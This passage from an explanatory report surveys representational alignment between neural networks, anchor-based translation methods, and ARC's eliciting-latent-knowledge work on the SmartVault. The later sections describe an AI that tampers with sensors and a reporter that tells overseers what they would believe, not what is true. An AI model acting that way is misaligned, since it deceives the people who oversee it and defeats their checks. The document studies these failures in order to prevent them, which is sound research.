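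Mahner and colleagues found no reliable link between how widely shared a model's dimensions were and either its size or its accuracy at classifying images. This result fits poorly with the Platonic hypothesis.

There is also some evidence that language models share concepts with people. Huh and colleagues reproduced an earlier finding that networks trained only on text place color words at distances similar to those people perceive between the colors. They also got roughly the same arrangement by counting which colors occur near each other in photographs.

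### The world or the training data?

One explanation for these similarities is that the world has a structure that any good predictor has to discover, as the theory of natural latents would lead us to hope. Another is that the networks learned from photographs people chose to take and text people chose to write, so the networks agree with each other and with us for much the same reason that students with the same textbook do.

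The color result could reflect human vision rather than the world itself, even though text and photographs are such different sources. People design cameras to record color as human eyes see it, and they invented color words to describe what those eyes see.

Monkeys provide better evidence. In Mahner and colleagues' study, models with more widely shared dimensions were also better at predicting activity in the visual cortex of two macaques, with a correlation of 0.74. Macaques don't learn from the internet, so the result suggests that human culture isn't the only cause of the agreement. But they are close relatives of ours with similar eyes, so the result tells us little about a mind with very different senses. The test also used photographs of objects that matter to people.

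Training data clearly has some influence. A model trained only on faces scored 0.056 on how widely its dimensions were shared, compared with 0.102 to 0.106 for similar models trained on many kinds of object. But both explanations predict this, because training only on faces also leaves out most of the world. Seven models of the same design, trained on different large web collections, had unusually similar scores, but people made all seven collections.

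Developers' choices may matter too. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that people often try to build AI that resembles human thinking, and that everyone uses similar hardware. They also say robotics has not yet converged as much as vision and language.

Some critics accept the similarities but not the Platonic interpretation. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) calls that interpretation unmotivated and objects that the statistical model of reality is not itself a representation, so representations can't converge on it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that some of the similarities may come from spurious correlations, and that similarity doesn't settle what a representation is about.

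A cleaner test would use networks trained on data that people had neither selected nor recorded with instruments tuned to human senses. I̶n the meantime

The two explanations are hard to separate, and both are probably partly right, since photographs of cats reflect both what cats are like and what people find interesting. Both also predict that today's models will share many everyday categories with us, but their predictions differ for an AI that learns mainly from its own experiments or from unfamiliar sensors. If the data explanation is mostly right, anchor variables that work now could be harder to find in such a system.

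### Why an overall score says little about one concept

Suppose a network monitoring the SmartVault has one number for what the video shows and another for whether somebody has tampered with the camera. The two numbers are independent, and the tampering number has a third of the other's standard deviation. A second network has only the number for what the video shows. The CKA between the two networks is 0.99, even though the second doesn't represent tampering, the concept that matters most.

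This happens because CKA gives most of its weight to whatever varies most. In Koepke and colleagues' comparison of vision and language models, three directions of variation carried 80% of the weight. Nearest-neighbor overlap is similarly insensitive to rare events. If one clip in 1,000 shows a theft behind a fake video, and a network places it among the ordinary clips, its overlap with a network that distinguishes the theft might fall only from 1 to about 0.998. If the test set contains no tampering, no score can show whether either network represents it. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) argues more generally that similarity depends on the inputs used for the comparison as well as on the models.

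A low score can be just as misleading. Mahner and colleagues found that the dimensions peculiar to one model affect its similarity matrix about as much as the shared ones do, so two models could share a concept and still look quite different overall. Hoy and Lutterbach (2026), in *Native Geometry vs. Linear Recoverability*, found something similar with matched data from two sky surveys. Agreement improved more clearly with model size when they measured it after fitting a linear map from one representation to the other than when they compared the original neighborhoods.

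To learn whether two systems share a particular concept, researchers therefore have to test for it directly, using inputs where it varies independently of everything else. For tampering, these would be pairs of episodes with the same video, where one episode is genuine and the other involves tampering.

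## How are shared points turned into a translator?

Two networks can arrange the same photographs in nearly the same pattern and still give them completely different numbers. To translate between the networks, researchers usually start with anchor examples, which are single inputs they show to both systems so that they can match up the results. Here is a small case where each network describes a photograph with just two numbers:

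| Photograph | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Cat (anchor) | (1, 0) | (0, 2) |
| Truck (anchor) | (0, 1) | (−2, 0) |
| Dog | (4, 3) | (−6, 8) |

Network B's numbers are network A's, turned by 90 degrees and doubled. Suppose the researchers don't know this and have matched only the cat and the truck. They want to find which of B's lists corresponds to A's list for the dog.

### Describing inputs by their similarity to anchors

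One approach avoids fitting a map altogether. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, describe each input by how similar it is to each anchor within the same network. If e(x) is a network's list of numbers for an input x, and the anchors are a₁ to aₖ, the relative representation of x is

r(x) = [cos(e(x), e(a₁)), …, cos(e(x), e(aₖ))]

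The cosine similarity of two lists u and v is

cos(u, v) = u·v / (|u| |v|)

where u·v is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |u| is the length of u as an arrow on a graph. In network A, the dog's length is 5, so its similarity is 4/5 = 0.8 to the cat and 3/5 = 0.6 to the truck. In network B, the same calculations give 16/(10 × 2) = 0.8 and 12/(10 × 2) = 0.6. The dog has the same relative representation in both networks.

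This works for any rotation or rescaling. Cosine similarity depends only on the angle between two arrows, which stays the same if you turn both together. Doubling every number multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by four, so the result stays the same. But a shift does change the result. If network B also added 10 to every number, the dog's similarities would become 0.89 and 0.90, and the dog would look slightly more like the truck. Researchers therefore usually subtract each network's average first.

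Moschella and colleagues tried this on 20,000 English words from two sets of word vectors, FastText and Word2Vec, trained on different texts. They scored each word by 1 divided by the position of its true counterpart in a ranked list, so 1 is perfect. The average score was 0.00 with the original numbers, but 0.94 in one direction and 0.98 in the other with 300 random words as anchors. They also trained a classifier on English product reviews and applied it to a Spanish network without further training. It scored 83 out of 100, compared with 44 using the original numbers and 90 on English reviews.

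Some networks differ by more than a rotation and a change of scale. Svendsen, Jakobsen and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Relative Representations with Learned Anchors and Whitened Inner Products*, tested small language models from the GPT-2, TinyLlama and Gemma families. With random anchors and cosine similarity, they found the right sentence in the other model only 0.3–10% of the time. They raised this to 82–96% with two changes. The first was whitening, which rescales a network's numbers to vary equally in every direction and so removes most stretching and skewing. The second was replacing single examples with weighted averages of many, which cancels some of the noise. These averages need many matched examples. In a test with images, the improvement leveled off only at around 5,000 to 10,000.

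### Fitting a map to the anchors

Orthogonal Procrustes finds the rotation or reflection that best moves one network's anchors onto the other's. (In Greek myth, Procrustes stretched or cut his guests to fit a bed.) Write each anchor's numbers in network A as a row xᵢ, and its numbers in network B as a row yᵢ. The method looks for the matrix W that minimizes

Σ |xᵢW − yᵢ|², subject to WᵀW = I

The condition on W means it can't change lengths or angles. Since the lengths are fixed, minimizing the distances is the same as maximizing Σ (xᵢW)·yᵢ, the total overlap between the moved anchors and their targets.

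To solve this, stack the rows into matrices X and Y, and calculate XᵀY. Any matrix can be split into a rotation or reflection U, a set of non-negative stretches Σ, and another rotation or reflection Vᵀ, which is its singular value decomposition:

XᵀY = UΣVᵀ

The best map is W = UVᵀ, which keeps the turning and discards the stretching. It is the best because its overlap equals the sum of the stretches, which is the maximum possible.

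For the cat and truck, XᵀY has the rows (0, 2) and (−2, 0). This is a stretch by 2 in both directions followed by a quarter turn, so W has the rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0). Applied to the dog, it gives

(4, 3)W = (4×0 + 3×(−1), 4×1 + 3×0) = (−3, 4)

The direction is right, but the length is half what it should be. The missing scale is the sum of the stretches divided by the sum of the anchors' squared lengths in network A, or 4/2 = 2. Doubling the length gives (−6, 8), exactly the dog's position in network B.

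### How many anchor examples are enough?

A general linear map can stretch and skew as well as turn. If network A uses d numbers per input, fitting the map takes at least d independent anchors, because each number in network B could depend on all d of them. An unknown shift adds one more, so a network with 768 numbers per input needs at least 768 or 769 anchors. A Procrustes map needs slightly fewer, because d − 1 independent anchors determine everything except whether to take a mirror image. Real networks often rely mainly on far fewer than d directions, so fewer anchors may be enough in practice.

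More anchors are needed when the data is noisy. Suppose network B's numbers for the truck were (−2, 0.4) instead of (−2, 0), an error of about 11 degrees. The best rotation would then be 84 degrees instead of 90. With more anchors, independent errors like this would tend to average out, but an error that all the anchors share would remain.

Near-duplicate anchors add very little information. Suppose the two anchors were at (1, 0) and (1, 0.1) in network A, as two photographs of the same cat might be. To find where a general linear map sends (0, 1), you have to take the difference between the anchors and multiply it by 10, so an error of 0.05 in one anchor becomes an error of 0.5. Relative representations have the same weakness, since two similar anchors give nearly the same similarity twice. If all the anchors were the same, each input would be described by only one distinct number.

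Moschella and colleagues compared several ways of choosing 300 anchor words. Words chosen at random did about as well as words spread as far apart as possible. But when they chose only from about 1,000 of the most common words, the score in one direction fell from 0.94 to 0.84. In a test on images, only one network represented each input with more numbers than there were anchors. Classifiers trained on that network scored 53–60 out of 100 when applied to other networks, compared with 75–85 for classifiers trained on the rest.

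### Translating without matched examples

Translation may be possible even without matched examples. Each network represents its inputs as a cloud of points, and if the two clouds have the same lopsided shape, only one rotation will fit one onto the other. Symmetrical clouds can fit in more than one way. For example, if sunny and overcast days formed mirror-image halves, a method could match one model's sunny days with the other's overcast days and get a perfect fit, though a single matched day would reveal the mistake.

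Researchers first developed unpaired methods to translate words. Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2017), in *Word Translation Without Parallel Data*, trained a map so that a second network could not distinguish the translated word vectors from real ones in the target language. They then used the best-matching words as anchors for Procrustes. But Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić (2018), in *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, found that the approach did much worse when some languages with many word forms were involved, or when the two sets of vectors came from different kinds of text or different algorithms. It became more reliable when words spelled the same in both languages served as rough anchors. Li, Luo and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple and Effective Approach to Robust Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, reported that unpaired methods still had 0% accuracy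 on many distant pairs, such as English and Japanese. Their method reached 14–56% between English and four Asian languages.

*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to networks that represent whole passages of text as vectors. Its method, vec2vec, trains on vectors for a million passages from each of two networks, with no passages in common. It learns to translate both networks' vectors into a shared space and back out. Training penalizes it if a separate network can tell translated vectors from real ones, if a vector changes when translated to the other network's space and back, or if translation changes how similar vectors are to one another. On new passages of the same kind, the correct vector was the closest of 8,192 candidates to the translated one 82–100% of the time.

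Some of this success was easy to achieve because networks built on the same base model already had nearly compatible vectors. The method also needs a lot of data. For one pair of networks, accuracy was 81% with 50,000 passages from one of the two, but only 1% with 10,000. Because training was unstable, Jha and colleagues ran it several times and kept the best result.

*mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) replaced most of this with a linear map. The method groups each network's vectors into clusters, then matches clusters between networks by comparing how similar each cluster is to the others in its own network. The matched clusters serve as anchors for relative representations, which are used to find approximate pairs for Procrustes. After some refinement, the method found the right match 96–100% of the time, using 60,000 sentences in total. It took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, whereas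 vec2vec takes one to seven days on a graphics chip.

Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues retested both methods in *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (October 2026) and added one of their own, which also starts by matching clusters. Their score is the average fraction of candidates that rank above the correct one, so 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Between text networks, vec2vec averaged 0.41 and mini-vec2vec 0.0003. Vec2vec did much worse than Jha and colleagues' results suggest, partly because Schnaus and colleagues averaged over runs instead of picking the best. They point out that you can't tell which run was the best without any matched examples.

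Matching images with captions is harder. vec2vec was close to chance, mini-vec2vec scored 0.223, and the new method scored 0.154. With 1,000 captions to choose from, a score of 0.154 would rank the right one about 150th on average. CLIP, a network trained on 400 million captioned images, scored 0.0006. The new method mostly got the broad type of scene right but missed the details. Still, other methods needed 100 to 500 matched pairs to do as well, and one never reached that score.

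The new method worked best where the two networks' representations were already very similar. But the usual similarity scores require matched examples, so without them you can't reliably predict whether the method will work or check afterward whether it did. I would therefore treat unpaired translation as a starting point. A modest number of matched examples seems well worth collecting, both to improve the map and to test it.

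### What can stand in for the human's half?

A person can't write down the 768 numbers that their brain assigns to a photograph, so researchers need a substitute.

Labels are the easiest shared points to collect. If people label enough images as "door open" or "door closed", a researcher can find the direction in the AI's numbers that best predicts the label. But each label records only one fact about what the person saw in the image.

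Similarity judgments show more about how concepts relate to one another. In the odd-one-out task, each choice shows only that one pair of objects seems more alike than the other two pairs. With many choices about the same objects, researchers can place the objects in a space where similar ones are close together, then use the objects as anchor examples.

Brain recordings directly provide a noisy list of numbers for each picture. Chen and Bonner's study used 872 photographs, barely more than the number needed to fit a linear map on lists of 768 numbers, even without noise. However, researchers may be able to combine data from different people. Schnaus and colleagues aligned one person's brain scans with another's without using any matched pictures, with an average score of 0.033.

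Another option is to change the AI's representation instead of translating it. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues did this for vision models in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (*Nature*, 2025). People organize concepts in levels, from fine distinctions to broad categories, and vision models don't capture all of these levels. The researchers trained a teacher model to imitate human similarity judgments, then trained other vision models to adopt the teacher's similarity structure. The resulting models predicted people's judgments better, including on a new dataset that covered several levels. They also reflected people's uncertainty better and performed better on unfamiliar kinds of images.

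A model like this should be easier to translate, but it is no longer the model researchers set out to understand. If genuine and faked footage look identical to people, training on human judgments could make the AI represent the two more similarly and lose some of its information about the tampering. Researchers could keep the original model and use the modified copy as an intermediate step in translation, since they can run any image through both. They would still need to search the original for whatever the copy had lost.

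### Matched examples and anchor variables do different jobs

Shared points can be anchor examples, which are inputs, or anchor variables, which are concepts. Suppose researchers run 1,000 images of the SmartVault through two networks. These matched examples can determine the map for the door, the lamp and even things nobody has a name for, as long as those things vary from image to image. The researchers don't need to know what the images show, but they can't tell from the finished map which direction stands for the door.

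An anchor variable, such as whether the door is open, identifies the concept. In a linear map, it matches one direction in the first network to one direction in the second and leaves the rest of the map undetermined, so you would need hundreds of independent variables to determine a large map. The theorems about natural latents concern variables, and they don't guarantee that a few matched examples will produce a good map of everything else.

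A map can also match whole inputs well while losing individual concepts. Dar's translated vectors were nearly always closest to the right target, but their average cosine similarity to it, after subtracting the mean, was only 0.49 to 0.71. That similarity is enough to pick out one sentence among thousands, but some of the sentence's content could still be wrong in the translation. Jha and colleagues' test on medical records shows the problem more directly. For one pair of networks, translated vectors matched the right record 60% of the time, but when they used the same vectors to guess ten diseases for each record, at least one guess was right only 19% of the time. With the networks' own vectors, at least one guess was right 76% of the time in one network and 88% in the other.

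Matched examples and anchor variables work well together because researchers can fit a map between two networks with the examples and then test it with the variables. For instance, they can check whether the map sends the "door open" direction in one network to the "door open" direction in the other.

### Can the map be trusted far from its anchors?

Suppose network A describes each vault episode with two numbers, one for what the video shows and one for how much tampering there was. If none of the anchor episodes involves tampering, the second number is always zero. If the anchors match (1, 0) in network A to (0, 1) in the other network, a quarter turn fits them all, but so does a quarter turn combined with a reflection. The first map sends tampering, (0, 1), to (−1, 0), while the second sends it to (1, 0). One matched episode with tampering would distinguish the two maps, but more ordinary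 episodes wouldn't. With more dimensions, many more maps would fit the anchors.

The evidence from real networks is mixed. Moschella and colleagues tried using Wikipedia sentences as anchors instead of translated product reviews. The English classifier's score fell from 83 to 79 on Spanish reviews and from 78 to 70 on French ones, and stayed at 66 on Japanese ones. So anchors on unrelated subjects can work fairly well if both networks can handle them. The vec2vec translators did worse when Jha and colleagues applied them to medical records instead of general-knowledge text. For pairs of networks with different base models, accuracy fell to between 1% and 60%.

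*Vector Linking via Cross-Model Local Isometric Consistency* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared the distances between documents in two text networks. The two networks' distances had a correlation above 0.8 for documents close together, but close to zero for documents far apart. An input's distance to a remote anchor may therefore be of little use for locating that input in the other network. In the same paper, Procrustes maps fitted to 15 anchors scored only 2–19% on a measure that combines the share of proposed matches that were right with the share of true matches that were found.

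Their own method starts with the 15 anchors. It compares documents by their distances to many small groups of anchors, then adds the matches with the most votes to the anchors for the next round. It scored 80–88%. In a separate test, the full method scored 71%, while a version without the added anchors scored only 2%.

A single map might still cover a whole space despite these results. Fifteen anchors are far too few to determine a map across hundreds of dimensions, and Dar's linear maps matched text from across a broad collection almost perfectly. The low correlation at long range may also arise partly because unrelated documents are all about equally far apart, which leaves little variation in distance to correlate across networks. But a good average score is weak evidence that a map works for a concept that none of the anchors involve. It is safest to include anchors near that concept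 and hold some of them back for testing.

Matched examples are easy to collect for two networks, because researchers can run any input through both, but harder to collect when one side is a person. If a fake video fools the person, showing it to both sides produces a matched example whose human half is wrong, and fitting the translator to more of these examples would only make it better at reproducing the mistake.

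## Does the method find the fact, or what a person would believe?

When a fake video fools a person, a search for anchor variables could find the person's mistaken belief about the diamond instead of the fact, because the belief can be recovered from both the human and AI ontologies, often more exactly than the fact can. This would do more damage than spoiling a few matched examples.

### One camera

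The figures in this example are this report's own calculations. Suppose the diamond is in the vault in 90% of episodes. Somebody tampers with the camera in 5% of episodes, whether or not the diamond is there, and the camera then always shows a diamond. Otherwise the image is accurate. A person sees only the image and believes it. The AI's internal state records both where the diamond is and whether anyone has tampered with the camera.

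When the two observables are the image and the AI's state, what the image shows has zero redundancy error, because you can work it out from either one. It also has zero mediation error, because an observable always mediates between itself and anything else. What the image shows is therefore an exact natural latent, and so is what the person believes.

The diamond does worse. The AI's state shows whether it is there, and an image of an empty pedestal shows that it is gone. But 90.5% of images show a diamond, and each of these has a 0.55% chance of being fake. That leaves 0.0494 bits of uncertainty about whether the diamond is there, or 0.045 bits when averaged over all episodes. The diamond doesn't mediate perfectly either. In the 10% of episodes where it is gone, the image still depends on whether there was tampering, which the AI's state also reveals. Tampering has an entropy of 0.286 bits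 in those episodes, so the mediation error is 10% of that, or 0.029 bits.

Both errors are small compared with the initial 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the diamond, so a lenient test would accept both variables. But selecting the best variable would always give the image, because its errors are zero whatever the probabilities are. If the data contains no tampering, the diamond's errors are also zero, and nothing in the data distinguishes the two variables.

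### Two sensors

The other option is to look for redundancy over two parts of the world. Suppose the vault has a second sensor of the same kind, and each is tampered with independently. One sensor leaves 0.070 bits of uncertainty about what the other shows, but only 0.045 bits about the diamond. The diamond also mediates perfectly, because once you know whether it is there, the sensors can differ only through independent tampering. So the diamond is a better candidate than either sensor's image.

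However, it doesn't beat every variable you could compute from the images. In this table, the redundancy error is the larger of the two sources' errors.

| Sources | Variable | Redundancy error (bits) | Mediation error (bits) | Wrong about the diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image and AI state | What the image shows | 0 | 0 | 0.5% |
| Image and AI state | The diamond | 0.045 | 0.029 | Never |
| Two sensors, independent tampering | What one sensor shows | 0.070 | 0 | 0.5% |
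| Two sensors, independent tampering | The diamond | 0.045 | 0 | Never |
| Two sensors, independent tampering | Both show a diamond | 0.043 | 0.0003 | 0.025% |
| Two sensors, independent tampering | At least one shows a diamond | 0.027 | 0.00004 | 1% |
| Two sensors, always tampered with together | What the sensors show | 0 | 0 | 0.5% |
| Two sensors, always tampered with together | The diamond | 0.045 | 0.029 | Never |

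A sensible person who watched both sensors would believe the diamond was there only if both showed it. That belief has a slightly smaller redundancy error than the diamond's actual presence, and almost no mediation error. "At least one sensor shows a diamond" does better still, although it is wrong about the diamond more often than a single camera. The two conditions narrow the search to a group of variables that nearly determine one another, but they don't identify which one is the fact.

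More sensors help a lot if the tampering is independent. With two groups of five, somebody would tamper with all five sensors in a given group only once in 3.2 million episodes. Either group alone would then leave less than a millionth of a bit of uncertainty about the diamond, and a person who watched all ten sensors would almost never be wrong.

If anyone who tampers with one sensor always tampers with the other, the figures are the same as for one camera. This is a serious possibility in the SmartVault, where the AI carries out whichever plan leads to the best-looking predictions. If some plans fool every sensor, the search will tend to select them over plans that fool only one.

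Christiano and colleagues approve of installing many independent sensors, perhaps with cameras that watch each other, but give two reasons not to rely on them. Sensors may no longer be enough once a sophisticated AI can carry out complex plans, and ARC wants a training method that works even in the worst case. It also seems dangerous and unstable to need more and more sensors to protect the diamond from the AI that is supposed to guard it.

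### Can better labels separate the two?

Friedl and colleagues also show that if the evaluator makes mistakes during training, and an agent can learn the pattern of those mistakes, then every agent that performs optimally simulates the evaluator. If the labels contain no mistakes, training may still produce a human simulator. Developers therefore need accurate labels for cases where a human simulator would be wrong, or some other reason for training to produce the direct translator instead.

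Christiano and colleagues tried both approaches. Their method is a game in which one player proposes a way to train the reporter and the other describes a situation in which it would fail. One plausible failure is enough to reject the proposal, even if the situation is unlikely.

One proposal is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label what happened. Say the camera's software has 100 flaws that a person could think of. The operator exploits flaw 9, while an observer considers flaws 12, 17 and 90 and concludes that nobody tampered with anything. A reporter that simulates the observer would get this episode wrong. But a reporter could simulate a more thorough person who checks all 100 flaws. This reporter would fit the labels as well as the direct translator does, and would still fail if the AI later exploited a fact about transistors that no human knew.

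AI assistants could teach people such facts, so that the labels covered more kinds of tampering. But training a network on data may take less compute than acquiring the same knowledge through any process that people can follow. For example, a system that explains why a protein folds as it does may take far more compute to train than one that only predicts its shape. ARC wants a solution that adds little to the compute needed to train the AI. Within that limit, even the best-informed people might not understand everything the AI understands, and a simulator of those people would fit every label.

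A more speculative proposal, called imitative generalization, searches directly for the changes to a person's model of the world that would most improve their predictions. But the best model might have no variable for diamonds, and then a person who adopted it couldn't say whether the diamond was in the room. Christiano and colleagues compare this to aliens giving us the code of a simulation that contains our universe. The right match between parts of the code and everyday objects might seem obvious once we had found it, but they want a procedure for recognizing it. Anchor variables could supply part of that procedure, so it is a real problem that a person's belief can pass the same test as the fact.

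### Can training favor the direct translator?

Another approach is to penalize reporters for how they work as well as for wrong answers. A penalty on complexity might favor a direct translator, which only needs to find each human concept in the AI's model, over a human simulator, which has to contain a whole model of how people reason. But the translator can grow more complex as the AI's model does, while the simulator's complexity depends only on the human model. If the AI represents a room as fields, the translator has to work up through atoms, molecules and solid objects before it can count the people in the room.

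A penalty on computing time is more promising. The predictor has already computed what happened, and a translator can reuse that work, whereas a simulator has to work out from the video what a person would conclude. But the penalty favors the translator only if the training questions require difficult reasoning that the translator can skip. Both might fail on a question that depends on breaking a code, for instance. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that some clever dataset would give the translator a large enough advantage.

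One could also penalize a reporter for waiting until late in the predictor's computation. If a thief puts a fake screen in front of the camera and the screen rips a week later, a translator can answer as soon as the predictor has computed that the theft happens, but a simulator has to wait until the predictor has computed whether the screen will rip. But a thief might tamper with the camera perfectly and steal the diamond only if nobody can detect it. The predictor may then compute that people will believe the diamond is safe before it computes whether the theft happens. A reporter that stops at the first sign of either fact would answer sooner but incorrectly.

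A simulator also works with any predictor that represents the video in the same way, whereas a translator depends on the details of one predictor. Penalizing reporters that work with many predictors might therefore help. But a simulator could avoid this penalty by checking which predictor it is working with and giving nonsense answers for any except the one it was trained with. The check could be simple if that predictor has a short description, as a simulation of many atoms that obey the same few laws might.

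The last proposal compares answers across episodes. If two episodes are nearly identical, but tampering is obvious in only one and the reporter mentions it only there, people should be suspicious. A more elaborate simulator might be able to give answers that look consistent to anyone who checks. Christiano and colleagues suspect that this is possible and might take less computation than honest translation, but they describe their argument as far from watertight. Christiano estimated in 2021 that there was perhaps a 50% chance that the whole problem can be solved in the worst case.

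Another researcher later proposed making translation useful to the AI by having it do part of its thinking, during training, inside a frozen copy of a human's model. To predict well, the AI would then need to put what it knows into human terms. It could do this by telling the simulated human what several imaginary extra cameras would show. That would be excellent information in ordinary episodes, but some tampering would fool the imaginary cameras too, and the simulated human would then believe that the diamond was safe. As in the two-sensor example, a variable about how things look can be nearly as useful as one about how they are.

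### Asking why two sensors agree

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) next proposed defining a concept by what causes its effects. Its *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (eliciting latent knowledge) describes the aim as distinguishing predictions in which the diamond really stays in the vault from those in which it only appears to because of tampering. The sensors agree in both cases, but tampering makes them agree for a different reason than usual.

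ARC illustrates this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells, each alive or dead, that change in steps according to fixed rules. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that moves one cell diagonally every four steps. Imagine scientists who don't know the rules but have two sensors, A and B, 25 cells apart on a diagonal. Each sensor fires when its cell is alive, which happens on 0.1% of steps. If the sensors were independent, A would fire and B would follow 100 steps later at a rate of 0.0001%. The actual rate is 0.01%, which is 100 times as high, so the scientists suspect that something travels from A to B.

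The scientists train a network to predict the readings. In the example, the network fills a grid at random, with 10% of cells alive, and simulates 1,000 steps. The scientists then look inside the network for an explanation of the pattern. If they treat all the cells as independent, they predict only the chance rate. A better explanation includes cases where a glider forms, passes A and reaches B without hitting anything. This gives a rate of about 0.004%, or 40% of what they observe, and a more careful calculation could improve on it.

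To classify a new case, the scientists check whether these events took place in the network's computation. If so, a glider caused the pattern. If not, it was a coincidence or something else. The scientists don't have to know the rules of the game, or even understand the explanation, if they can automate the search and the check.

This could avoid the trouble with the two sensors. "At least one sensor shows a diamond" summarizes the readings very well, but it isn't what makes them agree. Christiano and colleagues had already discussed a similar case, in which people believe that a bad vapor called miasma causes flu. If ten guests fall ill after a party because of a virus, a translator should report that miasma was present, since the virus normally causes the pattern that people explain by miasma. If somebody poisoned the guests, the translator should report that miasma was absent, even if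 people would think otherwise.

Two sensors can agree for more than one reason. Suppose gliders explain 99.99% of the correlation in the training data, and a device that imitates gliders explains the rest. An explanation that includes both would count the imitations as normal. One remedy is to accept a new case only if every explanation that accounts for at least 99.9% of the training correlation covers it. An explanation that mentions only gliders meets that threshold but doesn't cover the imitations, so the scientists would reject the imitations. The remedy wouldn't work if the imitations were common in the training data.

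The method can also reject real gliders. If the accepted explanation says that gliders form by chance at the start, it doesn't cover those from glider guns, which are patterns that produce gliders continually. The scientists wanted a detector for gliders, but they would have built one for anything unusual. ARC hoped to solve this by looking for the latest common cause of both readings, which is the glider itself rather than whatever made it. But applying this idea to one new episode requires defining what it means to explain a correlation in a single case, and ARC wasn't sure that this was possible in general.

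Another difficulty is that every new episode has some feature that is rare in the training data. You could always write an explanation that applies only when that feature is absent. It would account for nearly all the training data but wouldn't cover the new episode, so the method would reject every new episode. Preferring simple explanations might prevent this, but ARC was looking for a way to rule out such special cases by the form of explanations.

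### Many false translations fit the answers

An objection from logic applies even to a reporter that never tries to imitate people. We can treat the human answers as a list of sentences, and the AI's internal state as a collection of things their words could refer to. Training then searches for an assignment of words to things that makes the sentences true. Many assignments may do this, and one of them might match the word "diamond" to the AI's representation of eggs. If the human answers contain mistakes, training may favor an assignment that makes the mistakes true as well.

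If an AI's state consists of just 20 on/off values, it has 1,048,576 possible states. If people have labeled 1,000 of these with the answer to "Is the diamond in the room?", there are 2^1,047,576 rules that agree with every label but differ from one another on the unlabeled states.

Most of these rules are very complicated, so a penalty on complexity would exclude them. More labels also help, because few other things relate to each other exactly as diamonds, vaults and thieves do. The anchor test also excludes candidates such as the AI's variable for eggs, which can't be the anchor for "diamond" because it can't be recovered from the vault's sensors.

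These replies are less effective against a systematic trick. A reporter could predict what a person would say about each episode, then choose meanings for the words that make the statement true. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of sentences in first-order logic, the standard formal language of mathematics, is true under some interpretation. A reporter might therefore be able to construct a new interpretation for each episode, if the AI's state had enough parts. Its answers would be technically true but no more useful than a human simulator's. Requiring words to keep the same meaning across episodes would block this version of the trick, but it would still allow "diamond" to mean "what the camera shows".

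The researcher who raised the objection recommends training the reporter on the judgments of interpretability experts, who study how networks work internally. The experts would say what particular parts of the AI represent, and they could follow each concept from when it first appears in training. The evidence would then come from the AI's structure as well as from human answers about the vault. But the reporter would also learn any systematic mistakes the experts made. Interpretability research would also have to progress a great deal before experts could do this for a large model.

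### Could a finite set of labels ever be enough?

A related argument is meant to show that nobody can automate ontology identification with a guarantee of safety. Suppose a method takes a finite set of labeled easy cases and produces a reporter that never answers "yes" when the true answer is "no", and that correctly answers "yes" to at least one case outside the set. You could add that case to the set, run the method again, and get a reporter that handles another new case. If you could repeat this without limit, answers to a few simple questions would seem to settle every question of the same kind, however strange.

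The argument's supporters find this hard to believe because some answers depend on what people care about. Suppose a robotic surgeon could turn a dog into its own mirror image. Its organs would all look healthy, but the dog would starve because it couldn't digest food made of molecules with the usual handedness. Turning a dog around in space is harmless, and so is replacing a diamond with its mirror image. Labels for ordinary healthy and sick dogs don't seem to contain the information that mirroring a dog is disastrous. The supporters conclude that the two guarantees probably can't be combined, but acknowledge they have no proof.

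One weakness of the argument is that a reporter could keep improving forever without ever handling some cases. For example, it could learn to handle an easy video followed by one second of blank footage, then two seconds, then three, and never reach a difficult theft. The argument's supporters agreed that it may need a stronger assumption, such as that the method solves some percentage of the remaining cases each time.

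Certainty is another problem. If each round has an independent 1% chance of adding a wrong label, the chance of no mistakes after 100 rounds is about 37%. Running the method again adds no evidence beyond the original labels. The supporters suggested training separate reporters on cameras, microphones and laser scanners and accepting a "yes" only if they all agreed. This would reduce the error rate if the reporters' mistakes were independent, which is the same assumption the two-sensor example needed.

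Perhaps the most important reply for the SmartVault is that a reporter doesn't have to answer every strange question. It could answer "unclear" if somebody had taken the diamond apart and rebuilt it atom by atom. The AI could then choose plans that keep the diamond safe in the ordinary sense. In many cases between the easy and the unclear ones, the diamond is definitely gone but no person can tell. Solving those cases would be enough to protect the diamond, and the dog example doesn't show that this is impossible.

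The argument may also prove too much. A classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs could in principle learn some other distinction that fits all its labels, yet such classifiers usually work, because some concepts are much easier to learn than others. It remains to be shown whether the facts people want to ask about are similarly easy to learn when a person's beliefs about those facts fit the same labels.

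### ARC's current position

*A bird's eye view of ARC's research* describes most of the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) original proposals as alternatives that the organization no longer pursues. According to its home page, ARC now focuses on theoretical research into formal explanations of how neural networks behave. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, by a former ARC researcher, states that these explanations were meant to detect when a model's output has an unusual cause and to estimate the probability of very rare behavior.

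The second purpose now has priority. Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's view in 2026, sets out a plan to watch structure form in a network during training, use that structure to estimate how often the network would do something catastrophic, and then train the network to lower that estimate. Watching training matters because most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights were scrambled this way, it would be hopeless to inspect the finished network or look for anchor variables in it.

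In this plan, detecting unusual causes is optional and "mostly on the back burner". Nobody has yet turned the idea into a precise mathematical conjecture, although some at ARC remain optimistic about it. The same researcher thinks the most neglected part of the agenda is the question of what to align an AI to. That includes the technical problem of rewarding an AI for making the world better without also rewarding it for making people think the world is better.

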